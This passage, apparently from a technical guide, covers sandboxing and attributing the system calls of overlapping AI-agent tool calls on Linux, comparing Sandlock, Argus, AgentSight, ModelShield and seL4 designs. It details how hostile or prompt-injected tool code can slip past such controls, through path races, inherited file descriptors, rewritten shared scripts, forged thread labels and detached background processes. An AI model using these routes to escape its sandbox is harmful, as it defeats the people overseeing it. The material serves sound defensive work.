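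Reproducing what the kernel would have done is harder. A connection attempt can take a long time, and a signal may interrupt the action's call in the meantime. The kernel doesn't notify the supervisor when this happens, so the supervisor has to keep checking whether the action is still waiting, and clean up if it isn't. The supervisor also can't simply write the approved argument back into the action's memory. According to the Linux man-pages, such a write is never safe, because the action may have abandoned the call and begun using that memory for something else.

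Opening files this way is harder than making connections. A relative path depends on the action's current directory, and `/proc/self` refers to whichever process accesses it. Even if the supervisor has a private copy of the path, another thread can replace a directory along it with a symbolic link. The supervisor would then open the wrong file, using its own permissions because the action's Landlock rules don't restrict the supervisor.

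The newer call `openat2` helps because it can make the kernel reject any path that leads out of a given directory. In a 2025 post on LWN, a Linux news site, the developer of the Syd sandbox lists `openat2` and `pidfd_getfd` among the additions that let an unprivileged supervisor attempt race-free checks. According to the post, `execve`, `chdir`, `clone3` and some uses of `open` remain unsolved.

### Freezing everything else before a program starts

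A supervisor can't call `execve` on an action's behalf, because `execve` replaces the program in the process that calls it. The action has to make the call itself, and the kernel reads the program's path and arguments from the action's memory. If the harness inspects the arguments first, the supervisor must keep them from changing until the kernel has read them.

Sandlock keeps arguments from changing after the check by stopping everything that could change them. The code in docs.rs' *sandlock-core 0.8.2* distinguishes the other threads of the calling process from other processes in the sandbox that may share its memory. When an action calls `execve`, the supervisor lists every thread of every process in the sandbox and uses `ptrace` to stop all of them except the caller. It reads the arguments and passes them to the harness's function only after those threads have stopped.

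If the function approves, the supervisor replies "continue" and the kernel reads the unchanged memory. The kernel destroys the caller's other threads as a normal part of `execve`, so the supervisor only has to release the other processes. If the function refuses, the supervisor releases everything and the old program keeps running.

The list of processes has to be complete, because any missed process could change the arguments. So while the harness's function is active, Sandlock also traces every call that creates a process or thread, and registers each new process before it can run any code. On Wang and Zheng's workstation, Sandlock could create about 1,900 processes a second with this tracking, and roughly 30% more without it.

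Many programs start others through `vfork`, which suspends the calling thread until the new process has loaded its program. If Sandlock waited for that thread to stop, it would wait forever, because the thread can't respond until `execve` finishes and `execve` can't finish until Sandlock replies. Sandlock therefore skips threads that the kernel reports are in an uninterruptible wait. This is safe for a thread suspended by `vfork`, which can't run before the kernel has read the arguments. A thread waiting for a disk may wake before then, so a mediator that copies this design should confirm why a thread is waiting before skipping it.

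Freezing usually needs no administrator rights, like other uses of `ptrace` on a supervisor's own descendants. But it takes longer as the number of threads grows, and it briefly halts work unrelated to the new program. If several actions share a sandbox, any action that starts a program interrupts the others.

The benefit is also limited. Wang and Zheng warn that checking a program's name and arguments can't contain hostile code, because the code can rename a forbidden tool or reimplement it. They use the arguments mainly as a sign that an action has entered a new phase, such as moving from installing packages to running tests, so the harness can tighten the rules.

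### Refusing when the check can't be made safe

A freeze can fail if a debugger is already attached to one of the threads or the system's settings forbid tracing. Sandlock then releases whatever it has stopped and refuses the `execve` with a permission error. It likewise denies any operation for which neither the kernel's rules nor the supervisor can enforce the policy without a race.

Blocking a call when the freeze fails can disrupt legitimate work. For example, a test may be unable to start other programs once a developer attaches `gdb` to it. Allowing the call with a warning would be more convenient, but an attacker could then bypass the check by making the freeze fail.

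### A proposed change to Linux

Wang has been trying to make the freeze unnecessary. Wang's first proposal, in May 2026, was for the kernel to copy the arguments when the supervisor inspected them and use the copies when the call continued, much as Janus did. A reviewer objected that this spread special handling across too many parts of the kernel. Lutomirski later suggested giving the process a read-only region of memory whose contents only the supervisor controls.

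Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v7 0/8] seccomp*, adopts that suggestion. The supervisor writes the approved argument into a block of memory and seals it. The kernel adds the block to the process's memory, where no thread can change, move or remove it. It then resumes the call with the pointer set to that block. This resembles the read-only region in early versions of Janus, except that the kernel now protects it. The method also works for the program path in `execve` and needs no cooperation from the sandboxed program.

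That version, from July 2026, was still a proposal, so a mediator can't assume its kernel has the feature. Kees Cook, who maintains seccomp, had told Wang in June that he would rather not make user notification a security boundary, because it has so many corner cases. Wang replied that Sandlock would be the first user and its current workaround with `ptrace` was ugly and slow.

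## Running each action in its own process

Actions A and B shared a process, so one policy had to cover both, and they received six action-permission pairs instead of three. The simplest remedy is to start a new process for every tool call and restrict it before any of the tool's code runs. Every program the tool starts inherits the restrictions, so A's tests can't use the network access granted to B, and B's download can't reach A's files.

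Separate processes also get around the rule that a thread can't remove its own restrictions. The limits apply to the action's processes and end when they exit, while the harness stays unrestricted and can give the next action different permissions. Sakkinen mentions this advantage of pi-landstrip, which sandboxes each tool command separately. It can re-evaluate the Landlock policy for every command, so if the user agrees to wider access in a permission dialog, the next process can start with it.

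An action that runs in its own process can still have a broader policy than it needs. *From Translation to Superset* (2026) describes a production coding agent that runs each tool call through a policy check, an approval check and a sandbox. The sandbox has three modes: read-only, write access to the project directory, and full access. A test run that needs to write only to `/tmp/a` fits none of them well.

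### From fork to the tool's first instruction

Sandlock, the process sandbox by Wang and Zheng, starts an action in this order, according to Docs.rs' *sandlock-cli 0.8.3*:

1. The harness forks, which creates a child process with a copy of the harness's memory. The child joins a new process group, so the harness can later stop the action's processes together.
2. The child sets `no_new_privs`.
3. The child applies the action's Landlock rules to itself.
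4. The child installs the seccomp filter and sends the notification descriptor to the supervisor in the parent process.
5. The child waits until the supervisor is ready.
6. The child closes all its file descriptors except standard input, output and error.
7. The child executes the tool's command.

Until the last step, the child runs only the sandbox's own code. If any step fails, the child should exit without running the command. By default, Sandlock does not start on kernels older than Linux 6.12, because their versions of Landlock lack protections that Sandlock needs. The *sandlock Go SDK* (2026), from Multikernel, which develops Sandlock, lets developers accept weaker protection on older kernels if they name each protection they are willing to lose.

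Executing a new program also discards the child's copy of the harness's memory, which may contain API keys and the user's conversation. If the child ran a tool function directly after forking, the function could read all of this regardless of Landlock's restrictions. Environment variables remain after the new program is executed, so a harness that keeps keys there should use Sandlock's option for a clean environment.

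A and B still run as the same user, so Linux may let B attach to A as a debugger. B could then take control of A and use its permissions. Landlock prevents this. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a restricted process can debug another only if the target has at least the same restrictions. Optional rules also stop an action from sending signals to processes outside its sandbox.

The harness can usually end an action by killing its process group, but a background process may have left the group. Such a process keeps running under A's limits, which still apply after it leaves the group and after the tool call ends.

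When an agent starts a sub-agent that starts tools, each nested sandbox may add a set of Landlock rules. The limit is 16 sets per thread in the kernel documentation but 64 in the manual page, so 16 is the safer number to plan for.

In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a similar sequence that uses eBPF. Their system would work out which system calls each tool call may make, load that list into the kernel and only then start the tool. They have not mechanically verified the design, and it assumes that the agent has no other route to tools, files or credentials.

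### Open files that an action inherits

Forking copies the harness's file descriptors, and executing a new program closes only those the harness marked for closing. If the harness has `/repo/config.py` open when it starts B, B can read the file through the inherited descriptor, because Landlock's limits don't cover files that were already open. B could also inherit a connection to a password manager, which would be worse.

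Marking every descriptor helps, but one library that leaves a descriptor unmarked can leak a file into every action. Sandlock therefore closes every descriptor except the three standard ones, marked or not. It does this just before executing the command, because the child needs another descriptor to communicate with the supervisor until then.

A harness should also connect the standard descriptors to pipes rather than to the user's terminal. On older Linux systems, a program with access to a terminal could use it to control other programs running there. Landlock has a rule for device commands, but it doesn't apply to a terminal that was already open when the rule took effect.

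A process can also pass an open file to another process through a Unix socket, a connection between programs on the same machine. *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2026) explains that the rights Landlock attaches to a file when a program opens it stay with the open file, even if the recipient has no Landlock rules. An action therefore can't escape a limit on shortening files by passing an open file to an unrestricted process. But if action A opens a project file for reading and passes it to action B, B can read it. The harness should keep sockets between actions closed. Recent versions of Landlock can also stop an action from connecting to Unix sockets created by processes outside its sandbox.

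### Policies for actions A and B

Sandlock lets a harness write a separate policy for each command:

| | Action A: run tests | Action B: fetch documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Files it may read | `/repo`, system libraries | System libraries, certificates |
| Files it may write | `/tmp/a` | None |
| Network | None, unless the tests need a local database | `docs.example.org`, port 443 |
| What enforces the network limit | Landlock and the seccomp filter | The supervisor |

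With no network rule, Landlock denies every TCP connection and the seccomp filter blocks the creation of UDP sockets. If A's tests start a database on port 5432, the harness can allow that port either on any host or only on the local machine. Landlock can check the first rule without extra work for each message, but A could then send data to port 5432 on an attacker's server. The second rule requires the supervisor to handle every message. Putting A in its own network namespace avoids this choice but adds another mechanism to set up.

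Before B starts, Sandlock looks up `docs.example.org` once and gives B a private hosts file with the resulting address. A later DNS change can't redirect B to another server. But the supervisor checks only the address, so B could also reach any other site hosted at that address.

HTTP rules are more precise. Sandlock can send B's requests through a local proxy that permits only `GET` requests to `docs.example.org`. This would stop malicious code from posting a file's contents to a public comment form, though the code could still put data in a web address that ends up in the server's logs. The proxy can read encrypted requests only if B trusts a certificate authority that the sandbox controls.

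The harness can also limit how many processes an action starts and how much memory it uses, so a runaway test is less likely to slow B down. Sandlock counts the memory a program requests and kills the program if it exceeds its limit. Wang and Zheng consider this enough for buggy code, but for code that deliberately tries to exhaust memory they recommend control groups, which the kernel enforces.

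### Tightening a policy midway

One action may need different permissions at different times. If a single command installs packages and then runs tests, only the installation needs the network. Sandlock calls the harness's function when the action starts a program, so the function can withdraw network access once the test runner starts.

Most changes of this kind are permanent. The function can restore network access only to addresses that the original policy allowed, and it can't raise a limit on memory or processes after lowering it. It can also deny more paths, but the supervisor enforces these denials when the action opens a file, because one process can't add Landlock rules to another. Files that the action should never access still belong in the static Landlock rules.

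A malicious package that connects to the network during installation might keep using that connection after network access is withdrawn. Sandlock intercepts the calls that connect and send, but its documentation doesn't list `write` among them, and `write` can also send data over an open connection. If the harness can split the command, it is safer to run the installation and the tests as two actions, each with its own process and fixed rules.

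### File changes that the harness can undo

Sandlock can hold back an action's changes to a working directory. The supervisor intercepts file operations and redirects writes to a separate directory. When the action reads a file, it gets its own changed version if one exists and the original otherwise. By default, Sandlock copies the changes into the real directory if the command succeeds and discards them if it fails. A dry run lists the files that the command would add, modify or delete, then discards the changes.

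This lets the harness inspect the outcome before accepting it. For example, if the tests in A have modified the project's deployment script, the harness can reject the change even though every write was permitted. The harness can't undo anything the action sent over the network. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the harness accepts the action, but Sandlock doesn't do this yet.

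### What the evaluation measured

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. To measure startup time, they ran `/bin/echo`, a program that prints its arguments, 20 times after a warm-up and took the median. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds, and the whole command finished about 44 times faster than under Docker. The rounded times on Docs.rs are 2 milliseconds without a sandbox, 7 with Sandlock and 307 with Docker. At 30 commands a minute, Sandlock would add about 0.15 seconds per minute and Docker about 9.

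They also ran Redis, an in-memory database, with 50 simultaneous clients and 100,000 requests per run. The median of five runs was 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it. For reads, the figures were 74,200 and 73,900. These differences are within the variation between runs. Under Docker, Redis reached only about 76% of its speed without a sandbox. The project's own benchmark table shows a small slowdown under Sandlock, to 97.1% of normal throughput.

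The Redis test used Sandlock's default static rules, which the kernel enforces without involving the supervisor, so the result provides little evidence about features with more overhead. A build that opens thousands of files while Sandlock redirects its writes would need the supervisor far more often. Wang and Zheng ran Python, Node, `make` and `pytest` unmodified after granting access to the temporary directories these tools use, but they leave a systematic compatibility study to future work.

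Ten test cases checked whether the sandbox blocks what it should. Four tried to read and write files inside and outside the permitted directories. Two tried to connect to a permitted host and a forbidden one. Two checked that one process could read a private directory while a neighbouring process couldn't. The last two exceeded the limits on the number of processes and on memory. All ten gave the expected result.

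Ten cases are enough to show that the main rules work, but not that they are hard to bypass. Each case tests a known rule directly, and none involves hostile code designed to get around it. Wang and Zheng also built the system they tested. They exclude kernel vulnerabilities from the threats Sandlock is meant to withstand, and recommend small virtual machines for hostile code from many users.

### Splitting an action into stages

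Some actions need both private data and network access, so they could leak the data. Wang and Zheng address this with a pipeline, in which each stage runs in its own sandbox and passes its output to the next through a pipe. In their example, the first stage reads a private file and the second converts the text to capital letters. An attacker who takes over the second stage can't open the file and gets only the text that the first stage passes to it.

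The order of the stages matters. Suppose the agent has to check whether a project uses functions that a documentation page lists as outdated. One stage can fetch the page without access to `/repo`, and the next can compare the page with `/repo` without access to the network. A hostile page might mislead the agent in the second stage, but that stage can't send the project anywhere.

If the first stage reads `/repo` and the second sends a report to a server, the protection is much weaker. Sandlock doesn't check the bytes in the pipe, so a compromised first stage could hide secrets in the report, and the second stage would send them out without violating its policy. Wang and Zheng acknowledge this, and note that Sandlock also can't check whether a developer has divided the permissions sensibly.

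Even in the safer order, the second stage's result returns to the harness and enters the model's context. If the result contains private data, the model may include it in a later tool call that has network access.

### Tools that keep their state

A shell command is easy to run in its own process, but many tools are functions inside the harness. To run one of these functions separately, the harness has to send the arguments to a new process, load the function's libraries there and return the result. Loading the libraries may take far longer than Sandlock's 5 milliseconds. A function that uses an open browser session or database transaction is harder to move, because the new process wouldn't have that session or transaction. Sandlock can also restrict the harness process, but that applies one permanent set of file rules to every function. Tools that have to stay in the harness process need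 isolation within it.

Long-running tool servers raise a similar problem. A server may load a large code index or a model once and then use it for thousands of calls. Restricting the whole server gives all those calls the same permissions, and restarting it for each call means loading the index or model again. Sandlock provides a per-tool layer for such servers, `sandlock.mcp`. Wang and Zheng recommend that an MCP server keep running and start each tool call as a child process with a policy for that tool. The server has to be written to do this, and the child processes' policies don't restrict the server's own code.

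BoxLite's *mcp tool server* takes separation further by running each call in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. BoxLite acknowledges that starting a new machine each time is slower than reusing one. But reuse lets one call leave files or background processes behind for the next.

If loading data into memory is the slow part, a server can load it once and then fork a child for each call. The children share the loaded memory until one of them changes it. In an example on Docs.rs, four confined children use a 2 GB model without loading it again. Wang and Zheng created 1,000 such children in about 530 milliseconds.

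Forking a process for each call works best for data that every call may read and none has to change. Each child can read everything the parent had loaded, including another user's data. Any changes a child makes to its memory disappear when it exits. Forking copies only the thread that requested it, so a server that depends on several threads may not work properly in the child.

### Shared folders

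Actions in separate processes can still affect each other through the files they share. Suppose action C is allowed to edit the project but has no network access. Action D is allowed to connect to a server, and it runs a script from the project to publish documentation. Malicious code in C can rewrite that script. When D runs it, the attacker's code gains D's network access, even though both actions stay within their policies.

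The harness can reduce this risk by making scripts read-only for actions that don't need to edit them, or by holding back C's changes until it has checked them. But holding changes back doesn't give each action a fixed snapshot, because under Sandlock's default method an action reads the real directory for any file it hasn't changed itself. If the harness accepts C's changes while A is running tests, A may read some files from before the changes and others from after them.

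*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) takes another approach with BranchFS, a file system that gives each line of work its own branch, a copy-on-write version of a directory. BranchFS can merge a branch's changes in one step and doesn't need administrator rights. Creating a branch takes about the same time whatever the size of the directory. The paper also proposes a Linux system call that keeps only the changes from the first branch to finish. This suits an agent trying several solutions to one problem, but not actions A and C, because the user wants to keep the results of both.

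Builders can also make branches with OverlayFS, a Linux file system that combines a base directory with a directory of changes. Landlock treats the combined directory as separate from both. A rule on the base directory doesn't apply to the same files in the combined one, so the harness has to attach its rules to the directory the action will use.

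## Matching a system call to the action that caused it

When an action runs in its own restricted process, the kernel can apply that process's Landlock rules and seccomp filter without identifying the action. But a supervisor has to work out which action caused each held system call before it can choose a policy. This step, called attribution, is easy if the harness started the calling process for a single action. It is harder if the call comes from a tool inside the harness, from a process that is still running after its tool call has ended, or from a service that several actions share.

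### Three calls from two overlapping actions

Suppose one model response requests both A and B, and the harness starts them a few milliseconds apart on two worker threads. A's thread starts the test runner in a new process. B's thread fetches the documentation itself, because it uses a browser session that is open in the harness. The harness also has a pool of helper threads that both actions can use. Within 200 milliseconds, the supervisor receives three calls:

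1. The test runner opens `/repo/config.py` for A.
2. B's worker thread connects to `docs.example.org`.
3. A helper thread opens `/repo/config.py`. Malicious code in B gave it this task, so the supervisor should refuse the call.

Six signals could help the supervisor, and they point to different actions:

| Signal | Call 1 (really A) | Call 2 (really B) | Call 3 (really B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process ancestry | A | A or B | A or B |
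| Start and end notices from the harness | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| Time since the model's response | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| Names that match the tool call | A | B | A, wrongly |
| Identifier attached to the thread | A | B | B, if the pool passes it on |
| Caller identity from the kernel, one per process | A | A or B | A or B |

### Process ancestry

Every process has a parent, so a monitor that records each process creation can trace the test runner back to the harness. To link the test runner to action A, the monitor also needs the harness to register the first process it starts for each action. All descendants of that process inherit the action's label, so the monitor can match call 1 to action A. Calls 2 and 3 come from the harness process itself, where both actions have code running, so process ancestry can't show which action caused them.

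Control groups are a convenient way to register an action's processes. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose giving each tool call its own control group so that the kernel can manage each call's memory and processor time separately. New processes start in their parent's group, and a supervisor or an eBPF program can look up the group when a process makes a system call. The group can therefore also identify the action, provided the action can't move its processes to another group. The proposal covers only resource management, and its preliminary evaluation measured response times under memory pressure, not attribution.

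In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), King, Zhang and colleagues tested ancestry with concurrent agent sessions. They ran each session in its own container with its own copy of `strace`, a tool that uses `ptrace` to log the system calls of a process and its descendants. In 10 trials with three simultaneous sessions, they recorded 8,240 events, and no event in one session's log carried another session's tag. But the test only separated whole sessions, so two tool calls in the same session would have shared a log. They also exclude agents inside code editors and long-running agents that started before the monitor, for which the container gives no clean boundary.

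### How Argus links a request to a held call

Argus is a monitor that uses ancestry to block operations as well as record them. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, describe how it connects a user's request to a system call:

1. An eBPF probe copies the text that the agent sends to its model, just before encryption.
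2. Argus accepts a passage as the user's request only if the same text reached the agent through its command line, its terminal or a designated local socket. Text from a web page can't pass this test.
3. Argus stores the request under the agent's process ID. Each descendant inherits it on creation.
4. When a process in the tree tries to make a connection, for example, an eBPF program at a security hook looks for the destination in a table of permitted targets. If the destination is missing, the program aborts the call and stops the process, and a separate trusted program considers the request.
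5. If that program approves, it adds a permission and resumes the process. The kernel restarts the call, and the hook now finds the permission. Otherwise Argus kills the process and its descendants.

eBPF cannot pause a call, so steps 4 and 5 make the process wait and repeat it. Argus does this for network transmissions, file changes outside the working directory, deletions of files that existed before the session, and signals to processes outside the tree. It lets file reads go ahead immediately, so it would not hold call 1 or call 3.

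Argus attributes each operation to the session rather than to a tool call, so the permissions it derives from the user's request apply to both A and B. If call 2 needed approval, Argus would pause the whole harness, including A's worker thread, and a refusal would kill the agent.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with four models on 126 attack scenarios and 43 benign ones, using an agent that runs shell commands as subprocesses. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. With Argus, the share of attacks that failed ranged from 61.1% to 100% and averaged 74.1%. Without it, the average share of attacks that succeeded was 28.6 percentage points higher, and the agents completed their tasks about as often. None of the nine groups of attacks was built around overlapping tool calls. The researchers also acknowledge that Argus can't connect the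 work of agents that run in separate process trees and communicate through sockets or shared storage.

### Start and end notices

A harness can notify the supervisor when each tool call begins and ends. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that runs independent tools in parallel and emits one event before each tool call starts and another when it finishes, fails or is cancelled. If only one tool call is open, the supervisor can assign every system call from the agent to that tool call.

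AgentBouncer, the mediator that Joos and Pradel built, relies on such notices. Its start notice contains the tool call and the model's explanation for it, but its end notice doesn't identify the call. This is enough for their agent loop, which runs tool calls one after another. If A and B overlapped, the end notice wouldn't show which had finished. An identifier in both notices would solve that problem, but any system call made while A and B were both open could still have come from either.

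Notices can also go out of date before the monitor uses them. AgentSentinel, the defence that acted too late to save the password file, judges events after they happen, using the tool call as context. In runs without attacks, Joos and Pradel found that AgentSentinel blocked 36 benign tool calls, 29 of them (about 80%) because it judged an event against outdated tool context. These 29 were attribution errors, and they occurred even though the agent didn't deliberately overlap its tool calls.

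A mediator can avoid this by recording the action when it intercepts a system call and keeping that record with the call until it decides. Holding the system call also helps, because a tool usually can't finish and let the next tool call begin while its thread is asleep in the kernel.

*Cordon* (2026) gives the harness a more stable identifier for each tool call that has side effects. It requires the call to have a transaction identifier before it runs, and reuses that identifier when the agent retries a step or continues it in a later turn. If a tool can't describe its effects, Cordon rejects the call or records a violation. The identifier doesn't reach the kernel unless the harness also attaches it to a process or thread.

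### Timing and matching names

Some monitors try to reconstruct the link without help from the harness. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use eBPF probes to read an agent's traffic with its model outside the encrypted connection, while other probes record new processes, file operations and network connections. AgentSight combines three signals:

- It follows process ancestry to find everything the agent started.
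- It links a model response to events in a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- It looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the response in the arguments of later system calls.

A second language model then reads the combined trace and looks for suspicious behaviour.

Timing can't separate A from B because both came from the same response. Even when two actions come from different responses, malicious code in one can wait until the other begins. A half-second window can also miss much of a slow tool's activity. In AgentCgroup's 144 coding tasks, shell commands took 4–6 seconds on average and calls to sub-agents about 18 seconds. If a monitor correctly attributes the start of a new process, it can use ancestry to attribute that process's later calls, but this doesn't work for a tool that runs inside the harness.

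Matching names works well for a command such as `cat README.md`, which opens the file it names, but poorly for `npm test`, which may open thousands of files that never appear in the model's output. It can also produce a clear match that is wrong. If A's tool call names `/repo`, call 3 matches A even though B caused it. A supervisor that relied on the match would apply A's policy and give B the file.

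AgentSight slowed three developer tasks by 0.4–4.9%, or 2.9% on average. The rest of the evaluation consists of case studies. In one, AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37 and traced an attack from a poisoned web page to an attempt to send out a password file. In another, AgentSight showed that six sub-agents working in parallel on one project were delaying each other by competing for file locks. However, Zheng and colleagues don't report how often AgentSight linked an event to the right agent or tool call.

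### An identifier that follows the thread

If the harness labels each thread with the action it is working on, the supervisor can match a system call to its action by looking up the thread's label. ModelShield uses this method when it scans machine-learning models from public websites for malicious code. Such code may run when someone loads or uses a model, and ModelShield must separate its system calls from those of the surrounding software.

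*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, which wraps the functions that load and run models. When a program calls one of these functions, the wrapper writes an identifier into a kernel table under the current thread's ID. An eBPF program looks up the thread on every monitored system call and adds the identifier to the record. When the thread creates another thread or a process, a second eBPF program copies the entry for it. When Python code hands a task to a thread pool, ModelShield sets the worker's entry before the task starts, so the worker doesn't keep the identifier from its previous task.

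The identifier is sometimes missing, for example because a new process made its first system calls before ModelShield had copied the entry. ModelShield then tries other sources in a fixed order:

1. its table of thread-pool tasks;
2. its record of which thread or process created which;
3. a table that the application keeps for each thread;
4. the model currently under analysis.

The last step is reasonable for a scanner that examines one model in a dedicated process tree. When A and B are both running, there is no single current action, so it would be a guess. It is better to prevent the gap, as Argus does by adding a child process to its table during process creation, before the child can run any code. If a thread still has no label, a mediator should refuse its sensitive calls.

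Ali and Case tested ModelShield on 84 malicious and 252 benign model files. It flagged 47 of the malicious files and none of the benign ones. Most of the files it missed either failed to run properly or did nothing harmful during the test. In a scan of 145,000 public models, it found 41 malicious ones, including one that gave an attacker a remote command line. ModelShield followed that attack through four processes, which shows that identifiers can persist through a chain of new processes. Ali and Case measured how well ModelShield detects malicious models, but they did not test whether overlapping operations receive each other's identifiers.

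Two details matter more for a mediator than for a scanner. Linux reuses thread IDs, so an entry that remains after its thread ends may later label an unrelated thread. The monitor *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) can avoid this by storing its mark with the kernel's record of a process, which the kernel removes when the process ends. But it deliberately gives all threads in a process the same mark, so it couldn't separate calls 2 and 3 from A's work in the harness.

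The other detail is who can write the label. If the labelling function runs in the same process as the tools, hostile native code in B can call it and label its own thread as A. Thread identifiers are therefore safe for access decisions only if the harness also isolates its tools from the code and memory that control the labels.

### Event loops and worker pools

Many harnesses run several tool calls on one thread, using an event loop that switches between them whenever one has to wait. While tool call B waits for a web server, the same thread may run part of tool call A. A label that the harness set when B began would then also cover A's system calls.

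The harness has to change the label at every switch between tasks. Python's standard event loop already keeps separate context variables for each task, so a harness can store the action's identifier in one. But the kernel can't read that variable, and a label in a kernel table stays the same until the harness updates it. If the harness misses a switch, the next system call may run under the wrong policy.

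Investigators of cyberattacks have a similar problem with logs. If a log treats a long-running program as one unit, every input to the program appears to influence every later output. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a technique that divides the execution of event-driven programs into smaller units and logs each one separately. It reports much more accurate attack histories with low overhead. A unit that covers one turn of an event loop would be too small for an agent, because one action may take hundreds of turns. But a harness can identify the tool call that created each task, so it doesn't have to infer the boundaries from the program's behaviour, as this technique does.

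Worker pools make call 3 ambiguous. The helper thread was created before either action, so a supervisor can't use its creation to tell which action's task it is running now. ModelShield's solution works if the harness can intercept every handover to the pool, which is harder when the pool belongs to the language runtime. Node.js, which Claude Code runs on, executes JavaScript on a main thread but passes most asynchronous file operations to a small shared pool, so the thread that opens a file is usually not the one that ran the tool's code. Unless the runtime passes the identifier along with each operation, a supervisor can't tell which action requested the operation.

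### Background processes

Suppose a test in A starts a local web server in the background, and the tool call returns while the server is still running. A supervisor that relies on start and end notices would attribute the server's next system call to whichever tool call is open, or to none. If a later tool call is open, the server would also gain that action's permissions.

Checking the server's current parent doesn't help either. If the process that started the server has exited, Linux assigns the server a new parent, often the first process in the container. Cui and colleagues warn that an attacker can cause this deliberately by starting a detached process through a short-lived intermediary. The supervisor must therefore record each process's ancestry when it starts and keep A's label until the last process in A has exited.

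The harness also has to choose what happens when the tool call returns. If the agent needs the server for its next step, the server can continue under A's policy. If not, the harness can end every process in A's control group with one operation, including processes that have left the action's process group. The operation doesn't affect threads in the harness, so a tool that starts a background thread there needs other controls.

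### A caller identity from the kernel

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a design in which the small kernel seL4 identifies the caller. Each agent and each tool runs as a separate protection domain, a program with its own memory and permissions. An agent can call a tool only if it holds a capability, a reference that the kernel protects from forgery. Each capability contains a badge, a number that its creator sets and its holder can't change.

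When the payment agent in Alhindi's example calls the bank, the kernel delivers the badge along with the request. The bank looks up the badge in a fixed table to find which agent is calling and which function it may use. It never takes the caller's name from the request, so an attacker who controls the email agent can't pose as the payment agent.

The badge identifies an agent and a function, but not the individual tool call. If the payment agent makes two payments for different reasons, both arrive with the same badge. To distinguish actions, the harness would need a separate capability for each one, and preferably a separate protection domain. Alhindi's system fixes all domains and capabilities before it starts, which suits a team with a fixed job but not a coding agent that creates new actions as it works. seL4 lets programs create and revoke capabilities while running, but this would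 complicate the advance security analysis that Alhindi proposes.

One part of the test set-up comes closer to identifying individual calls. The tools of AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, ran outside seL4, so a trusted intermediary checked the badge and issued a signed ticket naming the caller and the function. The host ran the function once for each valid ticket. A harness could add a tool-call identifier to such a ticket.

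In 249 attack cases, each run three times, the attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could call every function and 7% when it could call only those its task needed. When a script took full control of the agent, the kernel blocked 73% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The experiments show the benefit of narrow permissions, but they don't test whether system calls can be matched to the right action when actions overlap. The prototype ran in an emulator, on a configuration that seL4's mathematical proofs don't cover.

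### Services that act for an action

Ancestry fails when an action works through a service that was already running. Suppose a test in A starts a database through Docker. The Docker service was running before the test, so the database process descends from it and not from the test runner. A's Landlock rules and seccomp filter don't cover the database, and a supervisor that relies on ancestry won't attribute the database's system calls to A. The supervisor can intercept only A's communication with the service.

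The safest option is to block that communication. Access to Docker's main socket usually gives administrator rights on the machine, so a coding agent's tests shouldn't have it by default. If an action needs a service, either the service or a proxy that the harness puts in front of it must identify the action and apply the action's policy.

Linux provides part of what a badge offers. A service can ask the kernel for the process ID of the program that connected to its Unix socket, and that program can't simply claim another ID. This works if each action has its own process, but tools that run inside the harness all share the harness's process ID. The ID can also be wrong if one process opens the connection and passes it to another. Alternatively, the harness can open a separate connection to the service for each action. The connection then identifies the action, as long as actions can't pass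 their connections to each other.

An action can also affect another program through a file. A poisoned test, for example, might write a script that a scheduled job runs an hour later. Agent-Warden follows such chains by marking any file that a marked process writes to and any process that reads a marked file. In a controlled test, it recovered a chain between processes that was missing from the application's own trace. It slowed the tested workloads by 0.2–3.5%. The mark shows only that a file or process is connected to the agent, not which of several overlapping actions wrote the file.

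### Attribution for logs and for access

Agent-Warden's method is useful for an investigator, who would rather have too many links than miss the scheduled job, but it would cause trouble if used for access control. A backup program that read the script would also receive the mark, and applying A's policy to the program would stop the backup. Agent-Warden also passes a child's mark to its parent when the child exits, so if the marks named individual actions, the harness would soon collect all of them.

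*Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) points out that access control requires a higher standard. If a system blocks operations based on the recorded history of processes and files, that history must be "complete and faithful to actual events". A missing event can hide an important connection, and a false one can implicate a harmless process.

Even a small error rate can produce many errors because programs make so many system calls. AgentBouncer made an average of 28,167 decisions per task in runs without attacks. If a mediator attributed 0.1% of that number to the wrong action, it would apply the wrong policy about 28 times per task. An investigator can check a doubtful log entry against other evidence and correct it later, but a mediator's wrong approval takes effect immediately. Attackers can also try to cause these errors, as B does in call 3.

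When a supervisor isn't sure which action caused a system call, it can still decide safely by allowing the call only if every action that could have caused it has permission to make it. As long as the true action is among these candidates, this rule never gives it a permission it lacks. Allowing the call if any candidate has permission would recreate the merged policy of an ordinary process-wide sandbox.

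The safe rule can block legitimate calls. If the supervisor has only timing information, C is {A, B} for all three calls. A and B have no permissions in common, so the supervisor correctly refuses call 3 but also refuses calls 1 and 2, which are legitimate. Recorded ancestry reduces C to {A} for call 1, and protected thread labels reduce it to {B} for calls 2 and 3. The supervisor can then allow calls 1 and 2 and refuse call 3.

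Timing and matching names should never be grounds for removing an action from C, because hostile code can influence both and so cause the action that made the call to be excluded. In a log, they can still help an investigator find the model response behind a suspicious event.

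## Isolating actions that must share a process

Action B fetches its page from inside the harness because it uses a browser session already open there. Suppose action A, which checks the project's files, now also runs in the harness, as a function on its own worker thread. If neither action can move to a separate process, the builder has to give them different rights within the same process. Giving each thread its own seccomp filter or Landlock rules doesn't work, because threads can access each other's memory and a reused thread can't remove its old restrictions.

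### Different rules on each thread

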